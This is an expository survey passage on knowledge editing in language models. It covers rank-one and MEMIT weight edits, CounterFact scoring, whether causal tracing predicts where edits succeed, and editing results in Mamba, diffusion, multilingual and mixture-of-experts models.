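Causal tracing changes hidden states during a single run but doesn't change the model's weights. Several groups that traced facts in new models also tried to change those facts permanently by editing weights at the traced location. If a small edit at that location makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the same edit elsewhere doesn't, that seems to be good evidence that the model had stored the fact at that location.

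### How a rank-one edit works

Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector that enters this matrix at the last token of the subject's name, and the value v = Wk is the MLP's output there. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they change W so that the key for "Eiffel Tower" produces a different value.

The first step is to compute the key, k*. The text before a name affects the hidden state at the name, so k* is an average over 50 short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower".

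Next they use gradient descent to find the new value, v*, a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when v* replaces the MLP's output at the last token of the tower's name. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower.

Then they update the matrix:

W_new = W + (v* − W k*) qᵀ / (qᵀ k*), where q = C⁻¹ k*

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how the entries of ordinary keys vary together. Multiplying W_new by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output moves by (v* − W k*) times the number (qᵀ k) / (qᵀ k*). The edit has rank one because it moves all outputs along one direction, and only the size of the move differs between subjects.

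C reduces the edit's effect on other subjects. Suppose keys had just two entries, the first always 10 and the second 1 for one subject in ten, including the Eiffel Tower, and 0 for the rest. The tower's key is (10, 1) and the Louvre's is (10, 0). If we left out C and used q = k*, the Louvre's output would move by 100/101 of the full change, so the model would place the Louvre in Rome too. With C, q is (0, 10), and the Louvre's output doesn't move. Real keys have thousands of entries and overlap in more complicated ways, so some of the change usually still reaches other subjects.

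### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

CounterFact pairs each true answer with a false one for the edit to insert. Meng and colleagues score the edited model in three ways:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
- Generalisation is the same share on reworded prompts.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as the Louvre, on which the old answer still has the higher probability, as it should.

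They combine the scores with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. For scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, it is

3 / (1/0.99 + 1/0.90 + 1/0.70) = 3 / 3.55 ≈ 0.85

The ordinary average would be 0.86, so the choice of average hardly matters here. But an editor that made the model answer "Rome" to nearly everything might score 1, 1 and 0.05, which gives an ordinary average of 0.68 and a harmonic mean of 0.14.

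| GPT-2 XL, 7,500 CounterFact edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1% |
| Rank-one edit | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. GPT-2 XL answers wrongly about many of the similar subjects before any edit, so the rank-one edit lowers specificity by only 2.7 points.

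Meng and colleagues then repeated the edit at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalisation peaked at the 18th layer, close to layer 17, where tracing had found the strongest MLP effect. Editing attention in the late layers made the model repeat the new answer, but the edit did not generalise. They took these results as confirmation that the traced MLPs store the facts.

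### Tracing peaks don't predict where edits succeed

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether its result also holds for individual facts. If tracing shows that one fact depends on layer 5 and another on layer 17, the first should be easier to edit at layer 5 and the second at layer 17.

They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLPs five layers at a time and took the largest normalised effect at any token as the layer's score. They then made a rank-one edit at each of nine layers between 1 and 28 and measured how far it raised the probability of the new answer:

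rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.81/0.90 = 0.90.

At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions, in which the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Once we know which layer was edited, tracing the fact therefore adds almost nothing to our ability to predict whether the edit will work.

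The ceiling on the scores may partly explain this. Rank-one edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, leaving few failures for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% presumably reflects the last layer's poor results. But Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and MEMIT, the mass-editing method from Meng and colleagues' follow-up paper, as well as other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, and that was in an artificial task where the model had to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, as in causal tracing itself.

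An edit can work at a layer where the fact isn't stored. For example, if GPT-J adds most of its information about the tower's city in layers 16 to 20, an edit at layer 6 can still add a vector for "Rome" large enough to outweigh it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do.

Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If they were right, a successful edit shows only that later layers can use an answer written at the edited MLP. It can't show which MLP originally held the fact, so it is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact where the edit was made.

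Tracing has more support as a guide to token position. Hase and colleagues accept that it helped identify the last subject token, where rank-one edits work better on average. They add that comparing tokens fact by fact would give stronger evidence than these averages.

### Mamba's three matrices

Mamba has no separate MLP, so Sen Sharma and colleagues tried rank-one edits on each of the three large matrices in its block. W_a feeds the state-space branch, W_g feeds the gate, and W_o produces the block's output. They tested each matrix at every layer of Mamba-2.8b and scored the edits on the first 2,000 CounterFact items.

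| Edited matrix | Where edits worked | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| W_a | Early to middle layers | Poor generalisation in the early layers |
| W_g | Early to middle layers | Sudden drops at some middle layers, decline after about layer 43 |
| W_o | Early to middle layers, with the best overall score | Decline after about layer 43 |

The decline in edit success after layer 43 is better evidence of location than the successful edits are. Knockout experiments found that information about the subject moves to later tokens at about layers 43 to 48. An edit at the subject's last token above those layers comes too late, because the end of the prompt has already received the old information. The decline confirms the route from the subject to the answer, but it would occur no matter which layers below 43 stored the fact.

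Editing W_o gave better results than editing the gate. Tracing would have suggested the gate, because only its effect was concentrated at the subject. Sen Sharma and colleagues link W_o's better results to the stronger causal effect of the block's whole output at the subject.

A simpler explanation is also possible: W_o would be the easiest matrix to use for overwriting a fact, even if all three helped to store it. An edit to W_o sets the vector that the block adds to the hidden state, so v* can be anything. The model multiplies the output of W_g by the state-space branch before it reaches the hidden state, so no change to the gate can have much effect where that branch is near zero. An edit to W_a has to pass through the convolution, the running state and then the gate.

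### Single-token edits in diffusion models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also tests editing in LLaDA and Dream. Park and Jo used MEMIT, which changes many facts at once and spreads the change over several adjacent MLPs. Its update for one layer is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁ K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of K₁ is the key of an edited fact, and each column of R is a change the layer should make to its output. C again represents the keys already in use, now with an adjustable weight. With four layers, the first makes a quarter of the required change, the second a third of what remains, the third half of the rest, and the last whatever is left, so each contributes about a quarter.

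Park and Jo edited 500 CounterFact facts in a single batch. They added one mask for each token of the new answer before computing the keys, because these masks can affect the subject's hidden state. They also scored the edits more strictly than Meng and colleagues had, requiring the model to write the right answer rather than just prefer it to one alternative.

In both LLaDA and Dream, edits worked best at the last subject token, still worked well at the first, and did much worse at positions after the subject. They succeeded over a wide range of layers but worked best in the early to middle ones. After editing, LLaDA gave the new answer on 91% of the original prompts and 56% of the reworded ones, and Dream on 97% and 51%. Specificity was only 19% and 20%, but the unedited models scored 18% and 17% because they could rarely complete the neighbouring facts.

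How closely the best layers for editing match the layers with the strongest tracing effects depends on the model. Park and Jo ranked windows of layers by tracing effect and by editing success. The two rankings correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well above the layers with strong tracing effects. The LLaDA result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' because it compares averages, and Park and Jo traced and edited different sets of facts. A fact whose trace peaks at an unusually high layer in LLaDA could still be easiest to edit at the usual layers.

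In DiffuGPT-m, the best token for editing also differs from the one where tracing peaks. Tracing peaks at the first subject token, but edits succeeded for 91% of facts at the last subject token and 62% at the first. Park and Jo chose the layers by testing edits at the last token, which favored that token, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

### Longer answers

Most CounterFact answers are a single token. To test longer ones, Park and Jo used KAMEL, a collection of facts whose answers vary in length, and edited 200 facts of each length. The table gives the share of edits after which the model wrote the whole new answer.

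| Tokens in the answer | Llama-3-8B | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | – | 100% | 97% | – |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 87% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 76% | 97% | 47% | 90% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 34% | 80% |

The diffusion models fail on longer answers because they generate them through partly filled texts that the editor doesn't account for. For the new answer "Inter Miami", the editor searches for a value that makes the model predict both words while both are masked. If the model fills in "Miami" first, it has to predict "Inter" with "Miami" already in place, which the search never included. Left-to-right models avoid this problem because they predict each token from the ones before it during both the search and generation.

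Park and Jo checked this in LLaDA, using edits after which the model predicted every token of the new answer correctly while all of them were masked. When they filled in the first correct token, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33% of cases for two-token answers and 53% for four-token answers. In one failure, the new answer was "trance", which takes two tokens, and the model wrote "dance".

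Their correction includes answers with randomly chosen positions already filled in when searching for the new value. For LLaDA, it also uses four times as many search steps. On four-token answers, the extra steps alone raised the success rate from 27% to 39%, and adding the partly filled answers raised it to 73%.

The correction leaves the edited layers and the update formula unchanged, so the location of the edits didn't cause most of these failures. A failed edit can therefore also be misleading. Someone who tested LLaDA only on four-token answers might have concluded that its early MLPs at the subject were the wrong place to edit.

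### Which layers to edit in Qwen and Llama 3

Choe and colleagues found strong effects of early attention in Qwen models, so they recommend that editors of these models target attention more than MLPs. They don't test the recommendation. Park and Jo's MLP edits in Qwen2.5-7B succeeded for all 500 facts, which suggests that editing attention isn't necessary.

They chose the layers by trying every window of four adjacent layers and ranking the windows by efficacy and generalisation.

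| Model | Layers | Best window | Relative depth | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 1 to 4 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 99% |
| LLaDA-8B | 32 | 4 to 7 | 0.13 to 0.22 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 7 to 10 | 0.25 to 0.36 | 100% |
| Dream-7B | 28 | 4 to 7 | 0.14 to 0.25 | 97% |

The efficacy scores are slightly inflated, because Park and Jo measured them on the same 500 facts they used to choose the windows. The exact windows are also somewhat uncertain, because when edits succeed almost everywhere, small differences can determine which window ranks first. That may be why Dream's best window is lower than Qwen's, even though Dream started from Qwen's weights.

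If Hase and colleagues are right, the perfect score in Qwen doesn't show that Qwen stores its facts in MLPs, because the edits may overwrite what early attention contributes. To test the advice from Choe and colleagues, researchers would have to edit the same Qwen facts once in attention and once in the MLPs, then compare the generalisation scores. If attention held a second copy of the old fact, an MLP edit might work on the original prompt but fail on some of the reworded ones.

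### From one language to another

Editing can also help test whether languages share stored facts. If a model uses the same weights to recall a fact in English and Catalan, editing the fact in English should also change the answer in Catalan.

Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, tried this in Àguila-7B, a model built on Falcon-7B. They translated part of CounterFact into Catalan, which gave them 11,229 facts in both languages. They then used MEMIT to insert 1,000 facts in one language and tested the model in both.

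The results depended on how the tokeniser split the subject's name. Tamayo and colleagues measured the overlap between the two versions of a name with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. If "London" were split into "Lon" and "don" and the Catalan "Londres" into "Lon" and "dres", the overlap would be 1/3. Edits carried over much less well when the overlap was 0.5 or lower than when the tokens were identical.

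This makes sense because the editor computes the key from the subject's tokens in one language. If the other language spells the name the same way, its key will be similar, and the edit can carry over even if the model has no shared representation of the city. Names with different spellings are the better test of shared storage, and the edits did worse on them. Tamayo and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why earlier experiments found weaker transfer to Chinese.

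Even when the tokens were identical, an edit made in one language had less effect in another. The new answer was usually still more probable than the old one, but by a smaller margin. Meng and colleagues' efficacy measure doesn't reflect this loss, because it counts only which answer is more probable.

The weak transfer seems to conflict with the patching experiments of Fierro and colleagues, in which an instruction taken from an English prompt worked on subjects in other languages. But they patched the last prompt token in the middle and upper layers, where the model may already represent "London" and "Londres" in a common form. MEMIT takes its keys from lower layers, where the spelling may still matter. An edit could therefore fail for the Catalan name even if both names lead to the same representation a few layers later.

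Tamayo and colleagues also looked for traces of the edits in attention. After editing in one language, they showed the model statements in the other, half with the new answer and half with the old. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head to tell the two kinds apart. The best classifiers were about 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that the edit changed the heads' output, because in CounterFact the old answer is always true and the new one always false. A classifier could score just as well by using a difference between true and false statements that was already present before the edit.

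The paper's own method, MEMAT, first edits the MLPs and then adds a small learned correction to the outputs of the best attention heads. It improved every score over MEMIT, by more than 10% in some cases. So attention can help a model use an edited fact, but the result can be explained without assuming that attention stores the fact.

### Editing a mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, changing a single expert is risky because the router may send a reworded prompt to other experts. Suppose the edited expert processes the subject in every original prompt but in only 60% of the reworded ones. If the edit had no effect through any other expert, it could hardly succeed on more than 60% of the reworded prompts. The edit also changes the hidden state that later routers receive, which may change the experts they choose.

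*MoEEdit* (2026) adapts the approach of locating a fact and then editing it to mixture-of-experts models, aiming to keep the routing stable. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) instead computes one joint update for all the experts in a layer. Calculating this directly would require inverting a very large matrix covering every expert, so the method rearranges the formula to use a matrix whose size depends only on the number of edits. The paper reports efficacy, generalisation and specificity comparable to strong existing methods, with editing up to six times as fast.

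A joint update doesn't require knowing which expert holds a fact, so its success can't show which one does. Tracing at the end of the prompt pointed to a single expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B and to a pair in Mixtral. To test that difference by editing, researchers would have to edit one expert at a time and compare the effect with that of editing other experts the router chose for the same prompt.
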